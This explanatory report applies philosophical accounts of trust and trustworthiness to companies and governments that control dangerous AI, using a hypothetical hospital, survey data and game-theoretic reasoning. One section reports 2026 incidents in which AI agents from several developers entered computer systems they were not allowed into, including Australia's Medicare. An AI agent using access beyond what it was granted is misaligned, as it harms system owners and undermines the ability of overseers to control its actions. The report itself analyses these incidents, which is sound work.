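# Trust and Trustworthiness in the Stewards of Dangerous AI

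## What do trust and trustworthiness mean when the trusted party is an institution?

Trust is willing reliance on another party in some matter, based on a positive view of how that party will act or ought to act. Philosophers have studied it mostly as a relation between two people. But people in modern societies also depend heavily on companies, ministries and international bodies, and it is an open question whether ideas about trust between friends and neighbours apply to these institutions. The question matters in practice for dangerous artificial intelligence, because a few organisations will control systems whose misuse or failure could injure people who have never dealt with them.

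Suppose a company trains an AI model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. The company's managers announce that they will keep the model in-house, let a few vetted customers use it for defence, and shut it down if it misbehaves. A hospital in another country runs some of that software. Its staff cannot see the model, the access logs, the customer list or any meeting where someone proposes an exception to the rules, yet their patients' safety depends on all of these.

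The company is an AI steward, meaning a body that controls dangerous AI on which other people's safety depends. A government is one if its army or security service holds such a model, and an international organisation would become one if states entrusted such systems to it. A board can dismiss the company's leaders, an electorate the government's, and member states the international organisation's, but the hospital's staff may well belong to none of these groups. What would make a steward deserve their trust? And should the governance of dangerous AI depend on stewards deserving trust, or on checks and rules that still work when the people in charge don't deserve it?

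### Reliance, trust, trustworthiness, distrust

To rely on something is to plan on the assumption that it will happen, whatever the reason. Campers rely on a tent to keep them dry, and people can rely on each other in the same way. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), describes the headteacher next door, who lets noisy children into the yard at midday, which reminds her to take a lunch break. If the children stay indoors one day, Hawley may miss her lunch, but she has no complaint against the headteacher, who never owed her a reminder.

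*Finding Trust in Government* (Faulkner 2018) treats trust as narrower than reliance because trust is willing. People who rely on something only because every other option is worse do not trust it, whereas parents who leave a child at a day-care centre because they think well of the staff do. The hospital's dependence on the AI company does not yet amount to trust, because nobody asked the hospital and it cannot decline. Similarly, whole populations may come to rely on a steward that few of them trust.

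According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust also requires accepting the risk of being let down, and past some point, the more a person monitors and constrains the other party, the less she trusts it. If the hospital could watch every use of the model, it would have little left to trust the company with.

Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. A childminder who would take excellent care of any child is trustworthy in that matter even if no parent has ever hired her. Trustworthiness requires at least competence and willingness, and goodwill cannot make up for missing skill. *Trust and Entrustment* (Appiah, 2017) gives the example of an infant nephew who is not trusted with the car keys because he may drop them somewhere hard to find. Whether the motive must also be of the right kind is disputed. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives trustworthiness priority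 over trust, a position with large consequences for policy.

To distrust a party is to judge that it should not be trusted in some matter. A person who has never heard of the AI company neither trusts nor distrusts it. Declining to rely on someone is not always distrust either. A colleague will hardly mind if people don't count on her because she is overworked, but she will mind a great deal if they suspect that she lies. People can also depend on a party they distrust, and they then usually try to protect themselves from it as best they can. The hospital, for example, might keep backups and a second set of defences.

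### Trusted to do what?

Trust is normally a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The political theorist Russell Hardin described it this way, and everyday cases support him. Appiah gives the example of a man who gossips but is scrupulous with money. A friend might sensibly trust him with a loan but not with a secret. People also say simply that they trust someone, and Faulkner thinks this two-place trust is real and cannot be reduced to a list of tasks. It expresses a general willingness to rely on a person, but nobody is willing to rely on anyone for everything.

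"Do you trust this company?" is an incomplete question until it specifies what the company is being trusted to do. A hospital might trust an AI company to guard its model against thieves, because the model is the company's main asset and the company employs good security engineers. The hospital might not trust the same company to delay a profitable release when a safety test gives a worrying result, and it might have no view on whether the company would report an accident that nobody outside had noticed. Evidence about one of these matters may be worthless for the others, so a good security record gives the hospital very little reason to expect the company to be open about accidents.

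### Predicting good conduct and expecting it

Two people who trust B to do X can have quite different attitudes. Faulkner distinguishes *predictive trust*, which is reliance plus a belief about the outcome, from what he calls affective trust, or more plainly *normative trust*. This second kind is reliance plus a normative expectation, a view about what the other party ought to do. A creditor who expects payment because the debtor fears the consequences of default has predictive trust, as does a driver who trusts the car to start. Hardin's account, on which people trust those who have their own interest in taking the truster's interests seriously, is also predictive.

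Faulkner's example of normative trust is waiting in a café for a friend. The person waiting predicts that the friend will come and also thinks that he ought to, because he knows she is counting on it. If he stays away without excuse, she may resent it, and he owes her an apology. A driver whose car fails to start is annoyed, but it would be odd to say that the car had betrayed her. Thinking that the friend ought to come is not enough for trust. If he is often late, she may believe that he ought to come soon but that he won't, and then she does not trust him to.

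In the AI case the two attitudes might look identical for years. One hospital administrator trusts the company to keep its model locked away because a leak would ruin the firm. Another takes the company's announcement as a commitment and holds the company to it. Then a rival publishes a similar model, and a leak would no longer be ruinous. The first administrator has lost her reason for confidence. The second still has hers, but it concerns what the company should do, which doesn't guarantee that the company will do it. Faulkner argues persuasively that cooperation based only on prediction is fragile in this way, because self-interest is the one motive that never goes away and it will sometimes favour cheating. Yet his remedy helps only if the trusted party treats other people's dependence as a reason for action, and outsiders cannot see whether a steward does.

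### Four combinations

Since trust is an attitude and trustworthiness a property, either can occur without the other.

| | The steward is trustworthy in the matter | The steward is not trustworthy in the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders trust it** | Trust fits the facts | Misplaced trust |
| **Outsiders do not trust it** | Lost cooperation, or misplaced distrust | Caution fits the facts |

People who misplace their trust lose whatever they put at risk. The hospital also loses time, because an administrator who believes the company's assurances may put off fixing its old software and will discover her mistake only when the hospital is attacked.

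The damage from misplaced distrust is less visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dishonouring people who deserved better and losing knowledge we could have gained by believing them. The loss of knowledge is serious with AI. Suppose the company truthfully warns that its model has found a flaw in the hospital's patient-record system, and the hospital's staff dismiss the warning as marketing. They are then worse off than if the company had been a stranger to them. Philosophers have written far more about misplaced trust, presumably because they think it does greater harm. That view seems reasonable for systems that could cause irreversible damage, though ignoring a warning can also lead to such damage.

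Trust in a trustworthy party can be a matter of luck. A hospital that trusts a sound company because it liked the advertisements would have trusted a bad one just as readily. Trust can also be justified but misplaced, as when a hospital studies good evidence carefully and is still deceived. Well-placed trust requires both that the party is trustworthy in the matter and that there is evidence of this.

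### Can an institution be trusted at all?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a company as if it were a large person, as this report has done so far. Most accounts of trust since Annette Baier's work in the 1980s tie it to betrayal. On these views, trusting another party means being ready to feel resentment or gratitude, which are responses to that party's regard for us. An object such as a tent has no regard for anyone, but it is much less clear whether a corporation does. Baier accepted that her account, which is based on goodwill, does not easily extend to organisations.

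*On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust* (Pouryousefi and Tallant, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with Volkswagen, which misled the public about its cars' emissions. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned, but the case raises the question of whether he or the firm was the right target for the public's anger. If a firm cannot itself decide or regret anything, blaming it seems confused, and on the usual theories, people can trust a party in the full sense only if they can blame it. Pouryousefi and Tallant conclude that philosophers have not yet given an account of trust in firms that solves this problem, though they think work on corporate agency may offer a way to one.

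Hawley asks what anyone would lose by giving up the idea that groups can be trustworthy. She argues that, for groups, reliability provides nearly everything people want from trustworthiness. A committee's published statement is like the reading on a complicated machine. Nobody vouches for it as a speaker vouches for her own words, but the designers, operators and maintainers can each do their jobs honestly or badly. Any resentment should be directed at these people, even if outsiders cannot name them, just as a homeowner can resent whoever wrote graffiti on her front door. On this view, the hospital should ask whether the AI company is reliable and whether its people are trustworthy, but not whether the company itself is trustworthy. Hawley does not claim to have proved that groups cannot be trustworthy, but she says the burden of proof now lies with those who think they can.

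The most permissive way to make sense of trust in institutions is to widen the notion of an agent. Karen Jones (1996, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*) wrote that only things with wills can be trusted, but that firms and government bodies have wills on a generous reading of the word. Townley and Garfield (2013), in *Public Trust*, start from practice. People trust and distrust institutions, individually and collectively, as well as the people who hold institutional roles, in those roles. Townley and Garfield hold that this public trust helps to constitute the public sphere and any society worth living in. A practice could be that valuable and still rest on a confusion about what institutions are, so their argument gives a reason to look for a coherent account of public trust but doesn't supply one.

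Ceva and Debief, writing on philanthropy and institutional trust, describe one sense of institutional trust as a relation in which citizens trust officeholders to carry out their functions in keeping with the institution's purpose. Because officeholders are people, this account avoids the puzzle of whether institutions can have feelings. It also differs from ordinary personal trust. A patient can trust the duty pharmacist to dispense the right drug without knowing who is on duty, and she would not for that reason trust the same person to water her plants.

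Bennett (2023) argues in *Trusting groups* that trust in an institution is not always trust in its role-holders, and his two counterexamples are hard to answer. People stay confident in an institution through a complete change of staff, or without knowing anything about the staff. They can also think well of every individual in a large bureaucracy while expecting its internal dysfunction to defeat their efforts. The second case ought to worry anyone who judges an AI steward by its founders or its well-known safety researchers. Even if these people are sincere, the hospital may have no good reason to expect the right decision, because that also depends on who can overrule whom and on what the rules allow when a deadline is close.

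Some survey evidence also supports this view. Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022), in *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, draw on a 2008 survey of 1,034 American households, taken during the financial crisis, in which respondents rated their trust from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Banks averaged 2.95, bankers 2.60 and people in general 3.33. If trusting a bank were only trusting its bankers, the figures for banks and bankers should have been about equal. The result shows that people separate the institution from its members. It is weaker evidence about what trust in a bank is, since respondents weren't asked what they trusted the banks to do, and some may have meant only that their deposits were safe. Pouryousefi and Tallant answer that people were also angry at the banks themselves, which is how people react to broken trust, but people can be angry at the wrong thing.

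Faulkner agrees with the sceptics that a government, like a car, cannot be trusted in the way one trusts a friend to turn up at a café, because it cannot reflect on the fact that someone is counting on it. Officials can reflect on this, he adds, but should not act on it. A friend ought to come because someone is waiting, but a licensing officer who granted a permit because an applicant was counting on him would be corrupt, since his job is to look at the facts of the case. The fitting attitude toward officials is therefore predictive trust, and believing that they are conscientious is one good reason for it. Faulkner still allows citizens a more general optimism that government will do what it ought to do, but only so far as the evidence supports it.

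Faulkner was not writing about companies, but the point also applies to an AI steward's safety staff. The hospital should want them to apply a sound rule to everyone, not to keep the model locked as a kindness to the hospital. Staff who could be moved by kindness could also be moved by a more insistent party to open it. The hospital should also want grounds for believing that the staff will apply the rule, which are hard to get from two countries away.

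Bennett describes a person who hears that a local factory is polluting the water. To find out whether this is true, she can accept the company's public statements, read the evidence it files with the regulator, or test the water. Most people who depend on an AI steward have access only to its public statements.

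## Why does O'Neill put trustworthiness before trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, a Kant scholar who also sat for some twenty years in the British House of Lords, thinks an institution should first try to be trustworthy and give people the means to check that it is, then leave them to decide whether to trust it. She thinks leaders get this order wrong when they respond to suspicion by trying to persuade people to trust them, as those who can offer outsiders little besides public statements tend to do.

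O'Neill puts trustworthiness first even though she thinks trust is important. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a selection from her Reith Lectures on BBC radio, starts with Confucius, who told a disciple that a ruler needs weapons, food and trust, and that if he cannot keep all three he should give up the weapons first and the food second. She also agrees with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that a person with no trust at all could not get up in the morning. But she disagrees with people who infer from this that a society should aim to have more trust.

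### More trust is the wrong aim

In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill challenges three common claims: that trust has declined, that there should be more of it, and that somebody should rebuild it. She calls more trust a stupid aim, and gives the example of people who trusted too much and handed their savings to Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole them.

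O'Neill argues that trust benefits the person who gives it only when the other party deserves it. People who trust someone hand over money, drop their guard, or stop looking for alternatives. This saves everyone trouble if the other party is trustworthy, but otherwise it makes the person who trusts easier to rob. As O'Neill remarks in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, misplaced trust can be quite valuable to those in the business of duping others. People should therefore want well-placed trust, which requires trustworthy parties and evidence of which ones those are, and a campaign to raise trust provides neither.

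Suppose, as an invented example, that ten AI companies each assure a hospital that nobody can use their model to attack its software, and that seven are right. The staff save a month of work on extra defences each time they rely on a true assurance, and lose twenty months to an attack each time they rely on a false one. If they believe nobody, they save and lose nothing. If they believe everybody, they save seven months and lose sixty. They come out ahead only if they can pick out the seven. If an attack lost them only two months, believing everybody would be slightly better than believing nobody, but picking out the seven would still be best. Whether a general rise in trust does good therefore depends on how many parties deserve it and how bad a mistake would be, and with dangerous AI a mistake could be very bad.

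O'Neill does not recommend suspicion as the safe default. Her 2009 lecture on auditing compares the Madoff investors with parents in Germany and the UK who refused the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The parents wrongly believed that the vaccine was riskier than the disease, and they exposed other people's children to measles as well as their own. Both groups failed to follow the evidence about the party they were deciding whether to trust, so the investors trusted too readily and the parents too little.

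O'Neill also objects to talk of rebuilding trust because trust is something other people give, so an institution cannot rebuild it. The institution can change its own conduct and show people what that conduct is. An AI company that hires a better communications team after an accident, but leaves the procedures that led to it unchanged, has worked on the wrong thing even if its poll ratings recover. If they do recover, the company has made matters worse, because outsiders will now take risks with it that they would earlier have avoided.

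### Honesty, competence and reliability

O'Neill says that to judge whether someone is trustworthy, people should ask whether that person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter concerned. Trusting someone who lacks any of these is a mistake. Some of O'Neill's friends are competent and honest, but she would not give them a letter to post, because they forget things. Others sincerely overestimate what they can do. She is glad not to have many friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest, though she admits that if she does, she hasn't spotted it. Forgetful people don't hide their forgetfulness, but, as O'Neill points out in the auditing lecture, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness or their schemes fail. Evidence of honesty is therefore the hardest to get and the easiest to fake.

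Like Hardin, O'Neill ties this judgement to particular matters. In the auditing lecture she narrows it further, arguing that people rarely need to judge someone's whole character and usually have to judge a single claim or commitment. After a road accident, for instance, they may need to know whether one driver is telling the truth about the damage to his car and whether the other will keep her promise to pay.

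AI stewards make both kinds of statement, and the three qualities bear on them differently. A company that claims its model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital has to be competent as well as honest, because measuring what a model can do is difficult and a sincere company may be wrong. A promise to withdraw the model if criminals get hold of it also depends on reliability. The managers may mean it and their engineers may be able to do it, but the company may still not withdraw the model because a large customer objects and nobody presses the point. One sincere announcement gives almost no evidence of reliability.

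O'Neill treats dishonesty as the most serious of the possible failures, calling deception "the real enemy of trust". A passer-by who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith is irritating but has not deceived anyone. A deceiver intends to mislead, and exempts himself from obligations he relies on others to meet. An honest mistake about the model might do the hospital as much damage as a lie. But a mistake teaches the staff to doubt the company's measurements, while a lie gives them reason to doubt everything else it has told them, including its account of what went wrong.

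### Judgement without guarantees

O'Neill thinks that no system of checks, however strict, can remove the need to judge who is trustworthy. One can ask whether auditors, examiners and the police are themselves trustworthy, and if more inspectors are added to check them, the same question arises about the new inspectors. She doubts that the question of who will guard the guardians has a complete answer, and concludes that even elaborate measures against betrayal ultimately rest on trust. People do not need trust where they have a proof or a guarantee, but in most of life they have neither.

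This claim means only that checks cannot eliminate the need for trust. It leaves open how far they can reduce it. A hospital that must take a company's word for everything is in a much worse position than one that need only trust three competing laboratories not to have made the same error. O'Neill herself wants standards, reporting and independent judgement of institutions. Her complaint in the Reith Lectures is about detailed controls and targets that get in the way of the work. But the claim does apply to AI stewards. Even if a company logs every use of its model, others must still trust the people who decide what to log and the people who read the logs.

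If guarantees can't cover everything, people need evidence, but O'Neill is less enthusiastic than most about the usual suggestion, openness. People trust their doctors and relatives without knowing everything about them, and they would trust a doctor less if she published her patients' secrets. Officials who know that the public will see every document may write bland ones. Publishing a great deal of material also doesn't help people who can't sort through it. O'Neill thinks the aim should be to reduce deception, and some kinds of secrecy don't deceive anyone.

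O'Neill's focus on deception rather than secrecy suits the case of dangerous AI better than a general demand for transparency does. A steward has good reasons to hide the details of its security, or exactly how a model defeats some piece of software, and it can keep those secrets while telling the truth about whether the model has escaped its control. But the same secrecy also protects a steward that is lying, and outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy alone which kind of steward they are dealing with. O'Neill accepts that some secrecy supports deception. Her account explains why we should object to deception, but deception is still hard to detect.

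In place of openness, O'Neill asks for information that people can trace to a source and check. Socrates preferred talking to writing because a text cannot answer questions. O'Neill thinks well-placed trust comes from being able to question people in this way, including strangers where possible. She also warns against counting sources, since buying extra copies of a newspaper does not make its story more credible. The warning applies to AI news, where a dozen articles on a new model may all go back to one announcement by the company that made it.

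### What pollsters measure

So evidence of how much people trust a party is not evidence of whether they should. O'Neill compares inferring one from the other to an advertisement claiming that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, to which she replies, "They jolly well can!" She also objects that opinion polls are not even a good guide to trust.

Pollsters ask about types of people and institutions. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90 per cent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. To answer, a respondent has to merge her opinions of many doctors and many tasks into one, although in ordinary life she might trust her own doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. O'Neill calls a uniform response to a whole type an *attitude*, and a response that distinguishes between cases using something known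 about them a *judgement*. A judgement can be poor because it ignores the evidence, but people can hold an attitude without any evidence at all, which is why pollsters can collect attitudes so easily.

What people tell pollsters also fits badly with what they do. O'Neill observes that people who say they don't trust hospital consultants are cross when their operations are late, whereas people who really doubt their tap water boil it or buy bottled water. She considers the objection that people may rely on what they distrust because they have no alternative, and answers that there usually is one for medicines, food and water. Where there is none, as with public goods and public harms, she grants that behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust.

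The hospital is in this position because it cannot opt out of depending on the AI company, so nothing it does shows whether its staff trust the company. That leaves only what the staff say, which O'Neill thinks is unreliable evidence even when people have choices. Customers can choose whether to pay for the company's products, but paying shows only that they trust it to provide a useful service. They may not have considered whether it would admit a break-in.

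O'Neill has not been entirely consistent about the polls. In 2002 she said there was good evidence that people *say* they trust less. In 2009 she described reported trust as falling during the decades when accountability grew, and took this as a sign that the remedy was wrong. That argument relies heavily on a measure she otherwise dismisses. In 2013 she said that polls over time show little decline, with judges and nurses still near the top and journalists and politicians still near the bottom. In *Onora O'Neill*, an interview with Reisz (2020), she conceded that there was probably more evidence of a crisis than in 2002, because so much communication now runs through digital intermediaries that can target people with invented stories. These shifts don't undermine her main argument, which would be just as sound if trust were rising.

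### Surveys about AI

Pollsters have since asked about AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 national samples, with fieldwork starting in 2024 or 2025. When asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, about 47 per cent of the whole sample gave a favourable answer and 35 per cent an unfavourable one. Nearly 12 per cent had not heard of AI, and most of the rest said they did not know.

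Among those with an opinion, 57 per cent were favourable overall, with 66 per cent across Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, and 61 per cent in a group of ten countries that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States. But the best predictor of a favourable view, overall and in most countries separately, was a person's general optimism about science and technology. That looks like an attitude in O'Neill's sense. People who like technology tend to approve of AI, and they might do so whether the bodies in charge of it behave well or badly.

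The survey also shows that we can learn little about stewards from a favourable answer. Flanders and Nungsari write that some people may welcome AI because they think legitimate institutions will govern it responsibly, while others may welcome it because they regard existing institutions as corrupt or useless and hope that machines will be less corrupt. These respondents would give the same answer despite having opposite views of the people who would run the systems, and the researchers say their data cannot distinguish between them. They also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their other values. In the group they call institution-trusting civic joiners, 56 per cent of those with an opinion were favourable, no more than in the sample as a whole, although in some groups confidence in institutions was associated with a better view of AI.

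Pollsters can get closer to the hospital's problem by asking people how much they trust governments, companies, international bodies and scientists to manage AI. But "manage" covers tasks as different as guarding a model and admitting an accident. A respondent may think that scientists would test a model honestly but could never stop a government from using it, and she has to average the two opinions into one rating. She might rate governments highly because she thinks well of her own or because she thinks very little of technology companies, and she might rate an international body highly because she has never heard anything bad about it.

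Such surveys can still show which stewards the public would accept, which matters to anyone designing an institution that needs consent. They can also show where people would dismiss a truthful warning from an AI company, in which case the company should have someone else announce it. But they rank stewards only by how much the public trusts them, and to learn how much trust each one deserves, we would have to examine the stewards themselves.

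### Trust without trustworthiness as a policy

Governments that want people to use AI have a motive to confuse trust with trustworthiness. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, criticise research and policy that looks for "levers" to raise citizens' trust in AI. They argue that much of this work aims to get people to accept and use the technology but doesn't examine whether the systems are any good. The result could be what they call manufactured trust, which Maggetti (2025), in *Worthy of Trust?*, explains as inflated trust that doesn't reflect a system's underlying quality.

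Busuioc and Maggetti have public administration in mind, where agencies already use AI in important decisions and have often relied on poor tools. A citizen who has learnt to trust such a system will be slower to appeal against its mistakes. Officials will then see fewer complaints and may take this as a sign that the system works. This last step goes beyond what they say, but it seems a likely result, and it would make manufactured trust hard for officials to detect.

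Busuioc and Maggetti also defend some distrust. They accept that unconditional distrust could damage public services, but argue that some "healthy skepticism" keeps pressure on those who develop and use AI to be fair and accountable. O'Neill, by contrast, worries that a culture of suspicion demoralises conscientious professionals until they become cynical, which gives the public real grounds for mistrust. The two positions are closer than they look, because Busuioc and Maggetti want scepticism about failures of particular systems, while O'Neill objects to suspicion of everyone regardless of conduct. According to Flanders and Nungsari, a 2026 article by the pair replaces the goal of maximum trust with calibrated trust, which tracks demonstrated trustworthiness and takes account of people's vulnerability and of accountability. O'Neill could accept that goal.

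Their argument concerns AI systems, but if anything it is stronger for stewards, who have plans of their own. A poor benefits algorithm does not gain from being trusted, but a body that controls a dangerous model may gain a great deal, in customers, public money, or freedom from regulation.

### Three disclosures in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks) entered computer systems that their developers did not own. Anthropic made a public disclosure on 30 July, and Google confirmed an incident in September after a press report. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the government on 10 September.

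If a developer's agent broke into the hospital's system, the staff would want the developer to tell them quickly and truthfully. The question is what the three episodes show about each company's competence, honesty and reliability in reporting such a break-in.

Competence comes first in time, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The interval between the agent getting in and the company discovering it measures how well the company watches its own systems. A company that finds an intrusion within hours and announces it after two weeks may be better at monitoring, and worse at telling people, than one that announces an intrusion within a day of discovering it but months after it happened.

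On honesty, Anthropic's disclosure is the most favourable of the three, since a developer that reports its own failure accepts consequences it might have avoided. This counts for less if the company expected the news to come out anyway. Readers also cannot tell from the disclosure whether it was complete, because a company that revealed some incidents and hid a worse one would publish something that looks the same.

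Google's confirmation is harder to interpret. Confirming a true report is honest, and denying it would have been much worse. But outsiders who saw only the confirmation could not tell what the company would have done if no journalist had called. It may have been preparing an announcement, may have told the affected parties privately, or may have hoped that nobody would find out.

OpenAI took between ten and forty days to tell the government about the access, depending on when in August it learned of it. The delay alone does not show deception, because engineers need time to find out whether an alarm is real, and a half-true warning can do harm. But while the company was checking, the officials responsible for Medicare could not check for themselves, and they were better placed to know what the agents might have touched. An honest company can therefore fail the people who depend on it by being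 slow. If OpenAI's staff had told anyone during that time that all was well, the company would be open to a charge of dishonesty, and people would need to re-examine its other statements.

Each company's explanation of how its agents got in is one more claim from the party under examination. If a developer blames an error in setting up a test, the explanation, if true, clears it of intending harm but counts against its competence, since preparing a safe test is part of the job. Such an explanation deserves more belief if it includes details others can check, such as dates, the names of affected organisations that are willing to speak, or records that an outside investigator has seen.

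One episode per company tells us very little about reliability, which means doing the same thing every time. The comparison is useful mainly because it gives people something to ask developers for. A developer could commit in advance to notify, within a fixed number of hours, the owner of any system its agents enter. After a few incidents, outsiders would know whether it keeps that commitment.

### Can the public judge?

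One objection to O'Neill's whole approach is that it requires people to judge evidence of trustworthiness, and hardly anyone can judge evidence about frontier AI. The hospital's staff do not know what a test of a model's hacking ability involves or which results should alarm them, so telling them to place trust well may amount to telling them to guess.

O'Neill agrees that most people can't assess the direct evidence, and says the same about medicine and finance. Patients often sign long consent forms without understanding any of them, and the forms protect doctors more than they inform patients. She argues that non-experts can use indirect evidence. In her example, a shopper who knows little about computers can still compare the specification, the brand and the guarantee. Savers who know nothing about banking can notice that their bank makes mistakes, sells products nobody can explain, and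 fails to answer sensible questions. The hospital's staff could ask an AI company in writing whether its agents have ever entered a medical system, and learn something from an evasive reply.

People can also rely on intermediaries. Reisz reports that the British bodies that gave O'Neill hope included the national academies, the Royal Statistical Society and the fact-checking site Full Fact. Such bodies can read the technical report and explain it to the public in plain words. O'Neill acknowledges that taking an expert's advice already means trusting the expert. But an adviser may be easier to judge than the subject it advises on, because people can see whether it has corrected its errors, who pays for it, and whether it has ever published something unwelcome to its funders.

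This is a good reply for most of life, but two of O'Neill's own examples limit it. Supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to Madoff. And before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold packages of risky loans so complicated that, as she notes, even people inside the banking system could not understand them. An intermediary doesn't help when the experts are confused too, as they sometimes are in frontier AI. Records of past performance are also less informative here. Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting a day, but a body that has correctly called twenty harmless models harmless has not shown that it would recognise a catastrophic one. The public can probably tell a careful steward from a careless or evasive one, but it will find it much harder to tell whether a careful steward's methods work.

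One kind of evidence takes no expertise to judge. The shop where O'Neill buys her socks takes them back without asking questions, and she trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. An AI company could do something similar by signing a contract to pay for any damage its model does to the hospital, or by giving an outside body the power to halt a release. The staff would not need to understand the model to check whether the company had made such a commitment.

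The comparison is limited, because the shop can refund the full price of a pair of socks but nobody can refund a death. The two cases also differ in whether motive matters. O'Neill listed motivation beside honesty, competence and reliability in the auditing lecture, but had dropped it by the 2013 talk. A shopper who has her money back doesn't need to know whether the shop is decent or merely wants her business. The hospital does need to know why the company keeps its promises, because it will still depend on them if they become expensive to keep.

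## Can a steward's own interests make it trustworthy?

The hospital's staff cannot see into the minds of the AI company's managers, but they may be able to work out what the managers stand to lose. Hardin thought most trust rests on such reasoning, as when people trust a plumber or a business partner because they think he has his own reasons to treat them well. If Hardin is right, a steward of dangerous AI can deserve trust without being virtuous, provided it has the right interests. Outsiders can study those interests more easily than a conscience.

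### What it means to encapsulate an interest

Hardin called his theory trust as *encapsulated interest*. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, he says of the trusted person, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". The trusted person does this because he values the relationship and wants it to continue. A plumber who wants a family to hire him again next winter has a reason to care whether their boiler works this winter, so their interest in a warm house becomes part of his interest in earning a living.

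For Hardin, it is not enough that two parties want the same outcome, because they can do so without caring about each other. The AI company and the hospital both want to keep the model away from thieves, and the administrator who counted on the company's fear of a ruinous leak was relying on this coincidence. One can tell coincidence from encapsulation by asking whether the company would act differently if the hospital's interests changed. Suppose the model finds a flaw in the patient-record system. The hospital needs a month of silence to repair it, but the company would like to announce the discovery tomorrow. The company will announce it if it merely shares the hospital's dislike of thieves, but it has a reason to wait if it values its dealings with the hospital.

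Encapsulation can also come from affection. In *Trust in Society*, Cook counts mothers and children as an example, since one person may value another's welfare so much that it becomes part of her own. The definition excludes people who help others purely because it is right, though Cook suspects that many apparent cases look more like encapsulated interest on closer analysis. A company has no affection for a hospital it has never dealt with, so the hospital would have to depend on the company's wish to preserve a relationship.

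On this theory, a steward can be trustworthy towards some people and not others, even in the same matter. Hardin (2004) points out in *Internet Capital* that someone who trusts a man and someone who distrusts him can both be right if trustworthiness depends on relationships, but not if it is a matter of character. A bank that pays the AI company millions a year may be right to trust it to report an intrusion promptly, while the hospital, which pays it nothing, may be right not to.

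Encapsulated interest does not guarantee good conduct. Hardin says only that the trusted person has a strong interest in living up to the trust, and he accepts that people sometimes act against such interests.

### Character and outside constraints

Hardin accepted that people can also trust someone because they know that person is morally committed to keeping agreements or strongly committed to being reliable. He thought these grounds for trust were much less common than encapsulated interest, both on the internet and off it.

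That judgement can be disputed. Suppose an engineer at the AI company reports a hidden accident to a regulator a week before she retires. She has no future at the company, and her former colleagues may never speak to her again. A defender of Hardin could say that she wants her friends to think well of her, or wants to think well of herself. But if interest includes the wish to think well of oneself, almost any conduct will fit the theory, and the hospital will learn little by looking at people's interests. It seems better to admit that some people are trustworthy for moral reasons and that strangers find them very hard to identify.

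Outside constraints can also make people behave well. Hardin describes third parties who vouch for someone, such as a neighbour who recommends a plumber or a professional body that tests competence, and third parties who more or less guarantee that person's performance. He presents both as ways to deal with people we would not trust in any strong sense. In his example of the limits of trust, few people would sell a house to a buyer who promised large monthly payments for twenty years under a contract no court would enforce. An enforceable contract lets the sale go ahead, but the seller then relies mainly on the courts.

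A law with heavy penalties could similarly make the AI company treat the hospital's safety as important, even if its managers didn't care about it. If someone enforced the law, it would serve the hospital nearly as well as encapsulated interest.

### When betrayal pays

Hardin's example of the house also shows that a continuing relationship can keep someone trustworthy only if the temptation to betray is limited. The formula below, which is standard in game theory and not Hardin's own, illustrates this limit.

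Suppose a steward gains an amount *v* in each period, beginning now, in which it keeps the trust of the people it deals with. A later gain is worth less to it than an immediate one, so it multiplies the value of each successive period by a *discount factor* *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The relationship is then worth *v* + *dv* + *d*²*v* and so on, which adds up to *v*/(1 − *d*). If the steward betrays the others, it makes a single gain *g* and they never deal with it again. A steward that cares only about its own gains will therefore keep trust as long as

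*v*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

With *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, the relationship is worth 20, so betrayal is in the steward's interest if it brings in 50 but not if it brings in 10. To resist a gain of 50, the steward would need a discount factor of at least 0.98.

The difference between 0.95 and 0.98 is larger than it looks, because the discount factor can also stand for the chance that the relationship survives from one period to the next. A perfectly patient steward that sees a 5 per cent risk each year that the relationship will end for some other reason can expect it to last 20 years on average. At 0.98 the average is 50 years. Few companies, and even fewer governments, plan that far ahead. If both sides know exactly when the relationship will end, the steward has nothing to protect in the last period, so the others will not trust it then. That leaves it nothing to protect in the period before, and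 the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

Reputation can strengthen the relationship. A steward who gains 30 by cheating a customer worth 20 comes out ahead if only that customer leaves, but not if a second customer of the same value hears about it and leaves too. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a collection Hardin edited with Karen Cook and Margaret Levi, gives a medieval example. Maghrebi merchants who traded over long distances developed rules and procedures that let them judge which other traders were trustworthy. The arrangement worked because they shared a written language and because a trader who betrayed another was likely to lose friends and status as well as income.

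But reputation deters betrayal only if people find out. If outsiders discover only one betrayal in ten, the steward usually keeps both the gain and the relationship, and with the same figures as before, a gain of just 3 is enough to make betrayal worthwhile. An AI company that would never cheat a customer openly might therefore hide an accident. Anything that makes discovery more likely, such as an outside inspector with access to the logs, gives the company a stronger interest in being honest, even if the inspector has no power to punish it.

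### How dangerous AI changes the calculation

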